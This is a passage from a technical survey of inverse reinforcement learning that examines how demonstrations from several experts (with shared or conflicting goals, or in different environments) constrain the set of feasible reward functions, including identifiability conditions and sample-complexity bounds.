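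A second objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Any history of the universe fits a degenerate theory whose laws list everything that happens, yet physicists find better theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the Occam's razor paper, points out that two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. This doesn't hold for rewards, because two explanations can predict a person's behaviour equally well while assigning opposite rewards, and an agent trained on the wrong reward would work against that person.

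People also talk about their mistakes. Someone who says "I should be exercising" while watching television gives evidence that their behaviour and their goal differ, but only if we assume the statement is sincere. Speaking is behaviour too, so this is another assumption about the planner. It is much milder than assuming that people are optimal, and most analysts would accept it.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. They note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and irrationality and often agree, which suggests shared normative assumptions. A racing team that asks several coaches how far each driver falls short relies on those assumptions. If the coaches agree, the declared bounds are more credible, but a bias they all share would go unnoticed.

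## What is left of the set when the experts disagree?

Intersecting the experts' feasible sets makes sense only if every expert pursues the same reward. Suppose one racing driver brakes late before a corner and another brakes early. The second driver may also want the fastest lap but be less skilled, or may want to save the tyres. In the first case, both drivers provide evidence about one reward function. In the second, there are two reward functions, and the intersection may contain neither. (A driver may also brake early because the car has weaker brakes, which is a difference in environment.)

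Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, note that much of the earlier research on multiple experts assumed that the experts shared a goal and differed only in reliability. But even one person can demonstrate two goals, as in their example of a driver who wants to reach a shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another.

### Two experts who both count as optimal

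Suppose the analyst assumes that two experts with different policies are both optimal. Every reward left in the set must then give both policies the highest achievable return, and other policies may have to tie with them. The optimal policies under any reward form a face of the occupancy polytope, such as a corner or an edge, and any face that contains both experts also contains the smallest face around them. Because the polytope's only inequalities are d(s,a) ≥ 0, that smallest face consists of every policy that uses only state-action pairs that at least one expert visits.

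If the experts differ in one state, the smallest face is the edge between them, and only mixtures of the two policies have to be exactly as good as the experts. In the two-action example, Poiani and colleagues treat the second expert as weaker, which leaves a strip of rewards. Treating both as optimal leaves only the line r₁ = r₂. When the choice affects the future, the action values must be equal, but the immediate rewards can differ. If γ = 0.9 and action 2's next state is worth 1 more than action 1's, action 1's immediate reward must be 0.9 higher.

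Each additional state where the experts differ removes another dimension from the joint set. In the problem with ten states and four actions, one deterministic expert leaves 40 unknown numbers. A second expert who differs in one state leaves 39, and one who differs in all ten leaves 30. In that last case, all 1,024 deterministic policies that combine the two experts' choices state by state must be equally good.

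Some of those combinations may be terrible. Suppose a race has two stints and the rules require each car to use both soft and hard tyres. One driver uses soft and then hard, and the other uses hard and then soft. If the state records only the current stint, any reward that makes both drivers optimal also makes soft–soft and hard–hard optimal, although both break the rules. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state), so it cannot make the value of the second choice depend on the first. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract example with the same structure.

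*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites later work that resolves the counterexample by constructing a different state. In the tyre example, the state could record which tyres the car has already used. Then neither driver visits the pair "already used soft, choose soft", so soft–soft no longer has to tie.

Suppose four experts move on a grid, one always left, one always right, one always up and one always down. If all four are optimal from every state, then all four actions are optimal everywhere, and the feasible set contains only uninformative rewards. Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" as an example of a task that no Markov reward can express.

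### Two experts who both count as nearly optimal

Positive bounds give the joint set some volume again. In the two-action example, suppose expert 1 always takes action 1 and expert 2 always takes action 2. If both have a declared bound of 0.1, the surviving rewards satisfy

−0.1 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.1.

This strip covers 0.19 of the unit square. The table, derived from the definition, compares it with two other cases:

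| Experts and declared bounds | Range of r₁ − r₂ | Area | Share that favours action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 only, 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 | 0.595 | 84% |
| Both experts, 0.1 each | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Expert 1, 0.1; expert 2, 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 | 73% |

The second expert reduces the area by two thirds, but the set no longer provides any evidence about which action is better. A smaller set can therefore be less useful to someone who has to choose an action. This set does imply that the wrong choice loses at most 0.1, which is useful if both bounds are correct for one shared reward.

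The behaviour in the last two rows is identical, so the last row favours action 1 only because the analyst declared expert 1 to be more skilled.

### Which policies can one reward single out?

Abel and colleagues study the reverse problem of finding a reward that separates a given set of acceptable policies from all others. In the strict version, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy worse. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that some reward makes a set of policies exactly the optimal ones if and only if the set consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of actions in each state. The policies of two deterministic experts who differ in two states can therefore never be the only optimal deterministic policies.

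The looser version requires acceptable policies only to be within some ε of the best and better than every unacceptable policy, which makes more sets of acceptable policies possible. With two states and two actions, for example, a reward can make every policy acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states. Action 2 only needs to earn slightly less reward in each state, so that taking it in one state loses less than taking it in both. Under the strict version, no reward can exclude only that policy.

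Even the looser version cannot separate the legal tyre strategies from the illegal ones. Abel and colleagues prove that the acceptable policies must be connected. From any acceptable policy, one can reach the best policy by changing the action in one state at a time, improving at each step. Every policy along the way is at least as good as the starting point, so it must be acceptable too. Soft–hard and hard–soft differ in both stints, so any path between them passes through an illegal strategy.

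Their algorithm for finding a reward uses this property to compare each acceptable policy only with its neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from it in one state. In the ten-state problem each policy has 30 neighbours, so two experts require at most 60 comparison policies instead of about a million. The algorithm maximises the margin between acceptable policies and their neighbours, and reports that no reward exists if the margin cannot be positive.

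Abel and colleagues applied it to random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, a single reward could express only some of the sets, and the looser version succeeded more often than the strict one. The success rate fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They caution that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

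*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) replaces near-optimality with a threshold. Good policies must earn at least c, and bad ones must earn less. For finite sets of policies, a single reward can separate good from bad in this way if and only if no mixture of good occupancy measures equals a mixture of bad ones. No single reward can separate the tyre strategies, because an even mixture of the two legal strategies has the same occupancy measure as an even mixture of the two illegal ones.

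But two rewards with separate thresholds are enough. The first gives 1 for each stint on hard tyres and the second gives −1. At γ = 0.9, thresholds of 0.9 and −1 accept both legal strategies and reject both illegal ones. Miura proves that several rewards can always separate deterministic good policies from deterministic bad ones, provided no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one. So experts who disagree may still share a goal that no single reward can express in the chosen state space.

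### A reward that none of the experts holds

Now suppose the goals do differ. Two drivers can choose a fast, slow or moderate pace. The first cares about speed and has rewards (1, 0, 0.9). The second cares about the tyres and has rewards (0, 1, 0.9). Each driver is optimal for their own reward, so the first drives fast and the second slowly.

If the analyst gives both drivers a bound of 0.1, the joint set excludes both true rewards, because each driver has a gap of 1 under the other's reward. The set still contains the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0), which makes fast and slow equally good and moderate worthless, though neither driver believes this. An agent trained on that reward would never choose the moderate pace, which gives each driver 0.9. The joint set also excludes the average of the two true rewards, (0.5, 0.5, 0.9), which would favour the moderate pace, because both drivers have a gap of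 0.4 under it.

Smaller differences in goals can fit within the suboptimality bounds. Suppose each expert's own reward differs from a common reward by at most δ in every entry. Switching between the two rewards then changes any policy's return by at most δ, in the normalised units used by Kim and colleagues. An expert who is optimal for their own reward is therefore at most 2δ short of optimal under the common one. For example, a bound of 0.1 can cover an optimal expert whose own reward differs from the common one by up to 0.05 per entry.

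### How can an analyst detect a conflict?

An empty joint set would reveal that the experts' goals conflict, but constant rewards prevent the set from ever being empty.

To detect a conflict, the analyst has to require that the choice of policy make some minimum difference. Abel and colleagues do the same when they design rewards from an ordering of policies. A reward of zero everywhere would satisfy all their weak inequalities, so they require a minimum increment between policies that should not tie.

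The following test adapts this idea to Kim and colleagues' linear programme. The analyst picks two policies that surely differ in quality, such as a professional's policy a and random steering b, and requires a to earn at least m more than b. The programme then finds the smallest common bound t that still admits a reward:

minimise t subject to Mᵀv ≥ r, (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv − r · d_k ≤ t for every expert k, and r · (d_a − d_b) ≥ m.

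With the usual limits on rewards, the ten-state problem has 51 unknowns. If every expert has the same declared bound and t exceeds it, no reward satisfies both the bounds and the minimum difference. An analyst who has no suitable pair of policies can instead require only that the best policy beat the worst by m, but must then solve a programme for every possible pair.

In the two-action example, suppose the analyst requires the actions to differ by at least 0.5. Whichever action is better, one of the two experts loses at least 0.5, so t = 0.5 and declared bounds of 0.1 fail. If the required difference is only 0.05, then t = 0.05 and the same bounds pass. So the result depends on how much the analyst believes the choice matters.

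The test is less sensitive when the experts make many decisions. Suppose two experts disagree on all ten of the separate, equally likely decisions used earlier, and the best policy must beat the worst by 0.5. The smallest common bound, t, is now 0.25, because one reward can make each expert right on five decisions and wrong on the other five. If they disagree on only one decision, t is zero, because a reward can make that decision a tie.

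Testing experts in pairs does not show whether all of them can be optimal under one informative reward. Suppose there are three actions and each of three experts always takes a different one. Any two of them can be optimal under the same informative reward, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the first two. All three can be optimal only if every action has the same reward, which is uninformative.

Known differences between experts can also expose a conflict. Kim and colleagues propose including these differences as constraints, and their lower bounds add up from one expert to the next. If the first driver beats the second by at least 0.1 and the second beats the third by at least 0.1, the third driver's gap is at least 0.2. If the analyst has also declared that this gap is at most 0.15, no reward satisfies all the constraints.

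Failing such a test shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. The goals may differ, a bound may be too small, or the required difference may be too large. If race results independently support the bounds, different goals become a more plausible explanation.

### Grouping experts by goal

An analyst can assume that the demonstrations come from several rewards instead of intersecting all the sets. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the task as taking a mixed collection of trajectories and returning a set of rewards, each with the trajectories it may have produced.

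Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this with expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between two steps. The analyst chooses the number of groups, K, and the algorithm starts with a random reward for each. In the first step, it calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each group, based on how likely the observed actions are under that group's reward. In the second, it refits each group's reward to all the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities.

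For example, suppose two equally common groups of experts choose between two actions, and one group takes action 1 with probability 0.9 while the other takes it with probability 0.1. If an expert takes action 1 once, the probability that they belong to the first group is 90%. If they take action 1 eight times and action 2 twice, the odds that they belong to the first group are about 530,000 to 1.

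With this sorting, poor skill can look like a different goal. A novice who shares the first group's goal but takes action 1 only three times in ten would be put in the second group, at odds of about 6,600 to 1. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use the same inverse temperature, 0.5, for everyone, so their model has no separate measure of skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method estimates skill, but it assumes the experts' rewards are variations on a shared one.

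Once the groups exist, a new trajectory is evidence of which goal applies. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues average the groups' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and train the agent on the average. If the two drivers' rewards were known and equally probable, the agent would choose the moderate pace. It would switch to the fast pace once the first driver's goal was more than 90% probable. The average is another reward that neither driver holds, but here it represents uncertainty about whose goal applies.

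Averaging requires a common scale, which behaviour does not provide. At an inverse temperature of 0.5, a 90-to-10 split between two actions implies a reward difference of 4.4, while a 60-to-40 split implies 0.8. The more consistent expert therefore has over five times as much influence on the average, even if both care equally. (These figures follow from their behaviour model.)

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tested the IRL step on its own, with a single expert in a 16 × 16 grid. Given 30 or more trajectories, their maximum-likelihood method earned a higher average reward than six alternatives. This result shows how well the method learns one reward, but not whether the groups are right.

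*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each demonstration its own reward instead of using hard groups. All the rewards come from a common distribution that the algorithm also learns, so what it learns from one expert influences its estimates for the others without forcing those estimates to agree.

One of their two models used the idea behind the relaxed feasible set a decade earlier. It starts from the set of rewards under which a policy is within ε of optimal in every state, but uses a probability distribution over ε instead of a declared bound. Rewards under which the policy falls further short of optimal therefore become gradually less probable, instead of being excluded at a fixed limit. In the two-action example, suppose ε has an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. If the expert takes action 1, a derived calculation gives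 a probability of about 14% that action 2 is better. With a fixed bound of 0.1, action 2 is better under 16% of the surviving rewards.

The grouping approach requires the analyst to know the number of goals, a weakness that later methods address. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process mixture, which lets the number of groups grow with the data, and report better results than earlier methods. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines a similar idea with neural networks. All the goals share one network that extracts features, and each goal has a smaller network that turns those features into rewards.

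Expectation maximisation can also settle on a poor grouping if it starts badly. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, first cluster the demonstrations by their features and start from those clusters. They prove that this start already gives nearly optimal rewards if the kinds of behaviour are distinct enough. In their experiments, it improved the grouping even in some cases where the proof's conditions may not have held.

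Real applications often provide only a fixed set of recordings. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that estimates rewards and groups together without interacting with the environment, and applies it to simulated tasks and a social network. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the work to real-life problems in which human operators manage conflicting objectives. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is among the latest papers on the problem.

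An analyst could combine grouping with feasible sets by intersecting the sets only within each group. The minimum-bound test could then check whether the members of a group can share an informative reward. Five experts can be grouped in only 52 ways, so the analyst could test them all. But deterministic experts always pass when each has a separate group, so the test cannot determine the number of goals without some preference for fewer groups. Separate groups also lose the benefit of observing several experts, because each expert's behaviour narrows only the set for its own group.

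## What do experts in different environments add?

Two drivers with the same goal can both drive well but behave differently because their conditions differ. For example, the best braking point comes earlier on a wet track than on a dry one. If the analyst knows how the conditions differ, each driver provides separate evidence about the same reward function. This evidence constrains the shaping component V, while weaker experts in a single environment reveal almost nothing about it.

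### One expert who randomises

Most results on this question assume entropy-regularised experts, with λ as the weight on their bonus for randomness. (1/λ is the inverse temperature.) As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain, such an expert takes every action with positive probability:

π(a|s) = exp{ [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / λ }.

Here Q and V include the expected bonuses. Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) − V(s) = λ log π(a|s), so the action frequencies reveal exact differences in action value. Combining this with the definition of Q(s,a) gives

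r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of V gives exactly one reward that fits the expert, and that no other rewards fit. Their formula is the 2021 one with the unknown −ζ replaced by a quantity the analyst can observe. In the problem with ten states and four actions, this leaves ten unknowns instead of 40.

Those ten numbers can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent moves between two states by pressing one of two buttons. Button A keeps the agent where it is, and button B moves it to the other state. State 2 pays 1 at every step and state 1 pays nothing. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the expert presses the button that leads to state 2 about 71% of the time. Up to a constant, every reward that fits this behaviour has the same form, with one unknown number w:

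- State 2 pays w more than state 1.
- Pressing B in state 1 or A in state 2 pays an extra 0.9(1 − w).

These results and the later figures for this example follow from the formula. The true reward has w = 1. At w = 0, the state doesn't affect the reward, but the expert earns 0.9 for pressing the button that leads to state 2. Both rewards produce the same behaviour because a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now. Cao and colleagues note that a common maximum-entropy model implicitly treats V as constant, as if the expert were short-sighted. In this example, that means choosing w = 0.

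Suppose the buttons swap functions. An agent trained on the true reward still heads for state 2 about 71% of the time. An agent trained on the reward with w = 0 keeps pressing the old buttons, so it heads for state 2 only 29% of the time. The two rewards differ only by shaping, but the shaping formula contains the old transition probabilities, so a reward change that doesn't affect behaviour in the old environment can affect it in a new one.

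### A second equation for the same reward

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics or a different discount factor provides a second formula for r. Setting the two formulas equal gives, for every state-action pair,

(V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁) − (V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂) = λ log π₂ − λ log π₁.

The analyst can observe the right-hand side, which gives 40 equations for 20 unknown values in the ten-state problem. The equations cannot determine all 20 values, because adding c to every reward raises V₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing either policy. At best, the analyst can recover the reward up to an additive constant.

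In the two-button example, suppose the second expert faces the original buttons but has a discount factor of 0.5. Under a reward with parameter w, this expert's log odds of heading for state 2 are 0.9 − 0.4w. The expert heads there 62% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.5, so w = 1. An expert with swapped buttons would also reveal w, because the log odds would be 1.8w − 0.9.

The randomness matters because if the expert with swapped buttons always chose the best action, heading for state 2 would imply only that w is at least 0.5. Optimal experts in different environments provide inequalities instead of the equations we get from entropy-regularised experts.

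### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if, for any functions u and ũ of the state, the statement

u(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)u(s′) = ũ(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s,a)ũ(s′) for all s and a

implies that at least one of u and ũ is constant. If two entropy-regularised experts share a reward and their environments meet this condition, the reward consistent with both either does not exist or is known up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping: no non-trivial pair of shaping functions, one for each environment, may turn the original reward into the same new reward.

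Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let P¹_a and P²_a be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. Place I − γ₁P¹_a next to I − γ₂P²_a, and stack these pairs of blocks for all the actions. The analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

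rank [ I − γ₁P¹_a , I − γ₂P²_a ] (stacked over all a) = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, so the condition allows only one free direction, the constant. Rolland and colleagues prove that the condition is equivalent to the one by Cao and colleagues. It depends only on the environments, so an analyst can check it before observing any expert. In the two-button example, the rank is 3, as required, whether the second environment has swapped buttons or a discount factor of 0.5.

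If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition is simpler: subtracting each action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1, so the actions must affect the next state in enough different ways. The same condition determines whether a single expert can identify a reward that depends only on the state, provided such a reward exists. In the two-button example, knowing that the reward depends only on the state would imply w = 1 without a second expert.

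Both groups tested the theory numerically with known policies and dynamics. Cao and colleagues used ten states and five actions. With one expert, their algorithm reproduced the policy but not the reward. With two experts, whose discount factors were 0.95 and 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, exactly the required number, in every one. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 cells where moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time for one expert and 20% for the other. (Their published pseudocode reverses the sign of the shaping component when it calculates the reward, so the theorem is the safer guide.)

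### What no number of experts can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable up to a constant when some variable evolves independently of the actions and the other variables, however many experts the analyst observes. For example, if the weather changes on its own, a bonus for every rainy day has no effect on how anyone drives, so the analyst cannot detect it from their driving in any environment.

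An analyst who wants to train an agent does not need to know the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that experts in two environments provide enough information to train an agent in a third exactly when an expert in the third would not narrow the reward any further. This requires that adding the third environment's equations raise the rank by exactly |S|. Every reward that fits the first two experts then leads to optimal behaviour in the third environment, whereas at least one does not if the condition fails.

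Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushed the agent. Each additional expert, up to the fourth, narrowed the set of possible rewards. With four experts, the recovered reward also worked under new wind distributions. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

Their other example was a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. It had 400 states, and the two environments differed only in the size of the random shocks. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Productivity took 20 values, so constants for each value account for only 20 of the 248 free directions. A short derivation shows that some of the others arise because capital evolves the same way in both environments, which makes shaping based on capital alone identical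 in both. Even so, the transfer condition held for a third environment with much larger shocks. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and investment, they could recover it exactly.

### How different must the environments be?

Even when the rank condition holds, errors in real data can make the recovered reward unreliable. Cao and colleagues point out that the reward is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the observed policies do not cause large errors in V.

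Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly this can go wrong in an example with two states and two actions. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but if β is small, both experts are also nearly optimal under the reversed reward, which penalises state 1.

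At β = 0.01, for example, the expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while the reversed reward implies 50.2%. An analyst would need to observe the expert's choice in state 0 roughly 50,000 times for the difference to reach two standard errors (also a derived figure).

In a new environment where state 1 is permanent and action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, an agent trained on the reversed reward would almost always stay in state 0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 in total discounted reward, including the bonuses. (Their printed definition of this environment applies the condition to state 1. A recalculation gives 4.81 with state 0 and about 1.1 with state 1.)

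They propose measuring the difference between environments with principal angles, which describe how far apart two subspaces point. Here the subspaces are the shaping directions of the two environments. Constant rewards belong to both, so the smallest angle is always zero and the next one shows how well the data can separate the remaining directions. In the two-button example, this angle is 84° if the second environment has swapped buttons and 15° if it has a discount factor of 0.5. In the example with β = 0.01, it is only about 0.4°. (These angles are also derived.)

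Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from at least two experts transfers approximately to any dynamics if the experts' environments differ enough. A reward learned from one expert can transfer to small changes in the dynamics. The single-expert result is therefore more useful to a racing team that changes its tyres than to one that moves from dry tracks to wet ones.

### Choosing where to watch an expert

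An analyst who can choose the environments can learn more from each expert. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study optimal experts whose reward depends only on the state, and separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity remains in every environment, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity arises when several rewards explain the expert's behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

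If the analyst can choose any transition probabilities, Amin and Singh show that a logarithmic number of experiments can remove the experimental ambiguity. A simple construction shows why so few can be enough. Suppose the analyst already knows the best and worst states and scales their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other state, the expert can either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. An expert who stays reveals that the state's reward is at least p. Each new environment can halve the remaining range for every state at once, so ten environments narrow each reward to within 0.001. (This construction illustrates the result and is not necessarily their algorithm.)

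In practice, the choice of environments is usually limited. A team can test a driver in rain or with worn tyres, but cannot change the laws of physics. Amin and Singh show that repeatedly choosing the most informative environment from a fixed list is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to entropy-regularised experts. Its algorithm first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the two-button example, one choice with swapped buttons provides about 18 times as much statistical information about w as one choice by the expert with a discount factor of 0.5.

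After n rounds, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments by Villin and colleagues, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows λ.

### Limiting ζ or limiting V

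Weaker experts in one environment and good experts in several environments resolve different ambiguities:

| Experts observed | Action losses ζ | Shaping component V |
|---|---|---|
| One optimal expert | Not negative | Free |
| An optimal expert and weaker ones, same environment | Capped for the mistakes the weaker experts make | Free, apart from the limits on rewards |
| One entropy-regularised expert | λ log π takes the place of −ζ | Free |
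| Entropy-regularised experts in two sufficiently different environments | λ log π takes the place of −ζ | Known up to a constant |

The two-button example shows why weaker experts in the original environment cannot replace an expert in a different one. The rewards with w = 0 and w = 1 differ by shaping, so every policy in the original environment has the same suboptimality gap under both. A weaker expert there cannot distinguish between them, however accurate its declared bound, but an expert with swapped buttons can.

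If the agent will work in the expert's own environment, the shaping component makes no difference, and knowing how bad the mistakes are is more useful. If the dynamics will change, even perfect knowledge of the action losses may not be enough.

The division is less strict for experts who don't randomise. If a new environment makes the usual best action unavailable, what an optimal expert chooses instead gives information about actions it had never taken. Differences in dynamics can also produce declared bounds for experts treated as suboptimal, but those bounds are often too loose to help.

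### When the assumed randomness is wrong

The equations treat every action frequency as a precise measurement of value, so their results depend heavily on the assumed form of randomness. Suppose an expert picks the worse action 1% of the time in every two-action decision, whether the mistake is trivial or disastrous. At λ = 1, the formula implies that the better action is worth 4.6 more in every one of those decisions.

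An error in λ is harmless if it is off by the same factor for every expert. The equations are linear in λ, so doubling every λ doubles the recovered reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The error can be much worse if the experts' true values of λ differ. In the two-button example, suppose the expert with a discount factor of 0.5 is also more consistent, with λ = 0.5, but the analyst assumes λ = 1 for both experts. This expert heads for state 2 about 73% of the time, instead of the 62% expected with λ = 1. The analyst then concludes that w = −0.25, which makes state 2 appear worse than state 1.

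The analyst could not detect the mistake from the data, because this reward fits both experts perfectly. An agent trained on it would head for state 2 only 21% of the time if the buttons swapped functions. Environments that differ more give some protection. If the more consistent expert had a discount factor of 0.9 and swapped buttons, the same mistake would give w = 1.5, which is too large but has the right sign.

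Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model, as do Villin and colleagues. In both cases, the guarantees gain an extra error term that depends on how suboptimal the experts are. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold when another strongly convex function replaces entropy, but the analyst must know which function describes the expert. They acknowledge that people don't follow the idealised model and leave open whether allowing other functions would describe real behaviour better.

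## How much data does it take to estimate the set?

Most results so far assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the experts' policies exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both from samples, so the feasible set is an estimate too.

Poiani and colleagues study how many samples are needed to estimate the set when one expert is optimal and the others are weaker. The analyst queries a simulator by choosing a state and an action. The simulator returns a random next state and one action from each expert in the chosen state. When the queries end, the analyst outputs an estimated set, which must lie within η of the true set in Hausdorff distance with probability at least 1 − δ. The estimation accuracy η is unrelated to any expert's suboptimality.

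The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any point in either set to the other set. Here, the distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their corresponding entries. An estimate can therefore fail by including rewards far from every feasible one or by missing a region of feasible ones. In the two-action example, suppose the true set is the strip 0 ≤ r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0.5 and the estimated strip has an upper limit of 0.6. The Hausdorff distance is 0.05, because lowering r₁ by 0.05 and raising r₂ by 0.05 reduces their difference by 0.1.

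### The cost with one optimal expert

Poiani and colleagues' first lower bound already applies when the analyst observes only an optimal expert. For any algorithm that meets the requirement, there is a problem in which the expected number of queries is at least of the order

SA (S + log(1/δ)) / [η² (1 − γ)²].

One family of hard problems explains most of this formula. Every action leads with equal probability to one of two permanent states, except that one action in one state may tilt the odds slightly. At γ = 0.9, a reward difference of 1 per step between the permanent states adds up to 9 after discounting, counted from the next step onwards, so a tilt of one percentage point changes an action's value by 0.09. A tilt of about 4.4 points moves the feasible set by 0.2, so no single estimate can be closer than 0.1 to both possible sets. Distinguishing 54.4% from 50% at two standard errors takes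 about 500 queries, and the tilted action could be in any of the S × A state-action pairs. These figures are derived from the construction. The extra factor of S comes from a second family, in which the analyst is unsure about an action's whole distribution over next states.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved the first lower bounds of this kind in 2023, for one expert and tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also showed that sampling every state-action pair equally often is optimal in the worst case. Poiani and colleagues extended the lower bounds to discounted problems.

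Almost all of this effort goes into learning the environment. If the optimal expert is deterministic, observing its action once in each state reveals its policy. If it randomises, the analyst has to see every action it takes, because the exact set depends on which actions those are. If the expert takes an action 1% of the time in some state, the analyst needs about 300 observations of that state for a 95% chance of seeing it. In the two-action example, missing the rare action would enlarge the estimated set from the line r₁ = r₂ to the whole triangle, an error of 0.5.

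### Why a weaker expert's rare actions are costly

With weaker experts, the frequencies matter as well. Let π_min be the smallest probability with which any weaker expert takes an action that it takes at all, and let q be the largest declared bound ξ_i divided by π_min. If q is below 1 and η is small enough, there is a problem that requires at least of the order of

q² S log(1/δ) / (η² π_min)

queries. The ratio q is roughly the highest cap that a weaker expert can place on the loss from an action it takes.

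Suppose a weaker expert in the two-action example takes action 2 10% of the time and has a bound of 0.05, so the cap is 0.5. An analyst who estimates the frequency at 8% would put the cap at 0.625. Another expert takes action 2 1% of the time and has a bound of 0.005, so the cap is also 0.5. Estimating the first expert's frequency with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 900 observed choices, while estimating the second expert's frequency with the same relative precision takes about 9,900. This explains the division by π_min. The factor q² reflects the size of the cap, since a 10% error in a cap of 0.5 is ten times as large as a 10% error in a cap of 0.05.

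### What uniform sampling achieves

Poiani and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm. It queries every state-action pair m times, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and outputs the feasible set of the resulting problem. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of queries it needs is

max { q₁² S log(1/δ) / (η² π_min), q₂² SA (S + log(1/δ)) / [η² (1 − γ)²] }.

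Here q₁ is the smaller of q and 1/(1 − γ), and q₂ is the larger of q₁ and 1. (One line of the proof prints π_min squared in the first term, but the steps before it give π_min.)

If ξ_i/π_min is at most 1 for every weaker expert, q₁ equals q and q₂ equals 1. The two terms then match the two lower bounds, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. If the ratio exceeds 1 for any of them, the guarantee worsens faster than the lower bounds grow, and Poiani and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work. The factor q₂ appears because errors in the transition probabilities distort the estimate of how often a weaker expert visits each state. In the proof, the resulting error in an action loss is proportional to the loss, which can be as large as q₁.

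At least some of the gap is an artefact of the analysis. At γ = 0.9, a weaker expert with a bound of 10 excludes no rewards, but raises q₂ to 10 and multiplies the second term by 100. An analyst could ignore that expert and estimate the same set with only the data needed for a single expert. A more practical difficulty is that the analyst must know π_min in advance to choose m.

### A worked case

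For the problem with ten states and four actions, we use γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05, a declared bound of 0.05 and π_min = 0.1. Both terms contain the factor S/η², so we leave it out, along with the constants. The single-expert term is 100 × 4 × (10 + 3) = 5,200. The extra term is 0.5² × 3 / 0.1 = 7.5, which is about 700 times smaller.

The table shows how the guarantee for uniform sampling changes as the weaker expert's rarest action becomes rarer:

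| π_min | q₁ | Single-expert term, times q₂² | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5,200 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5,200 | 60 |
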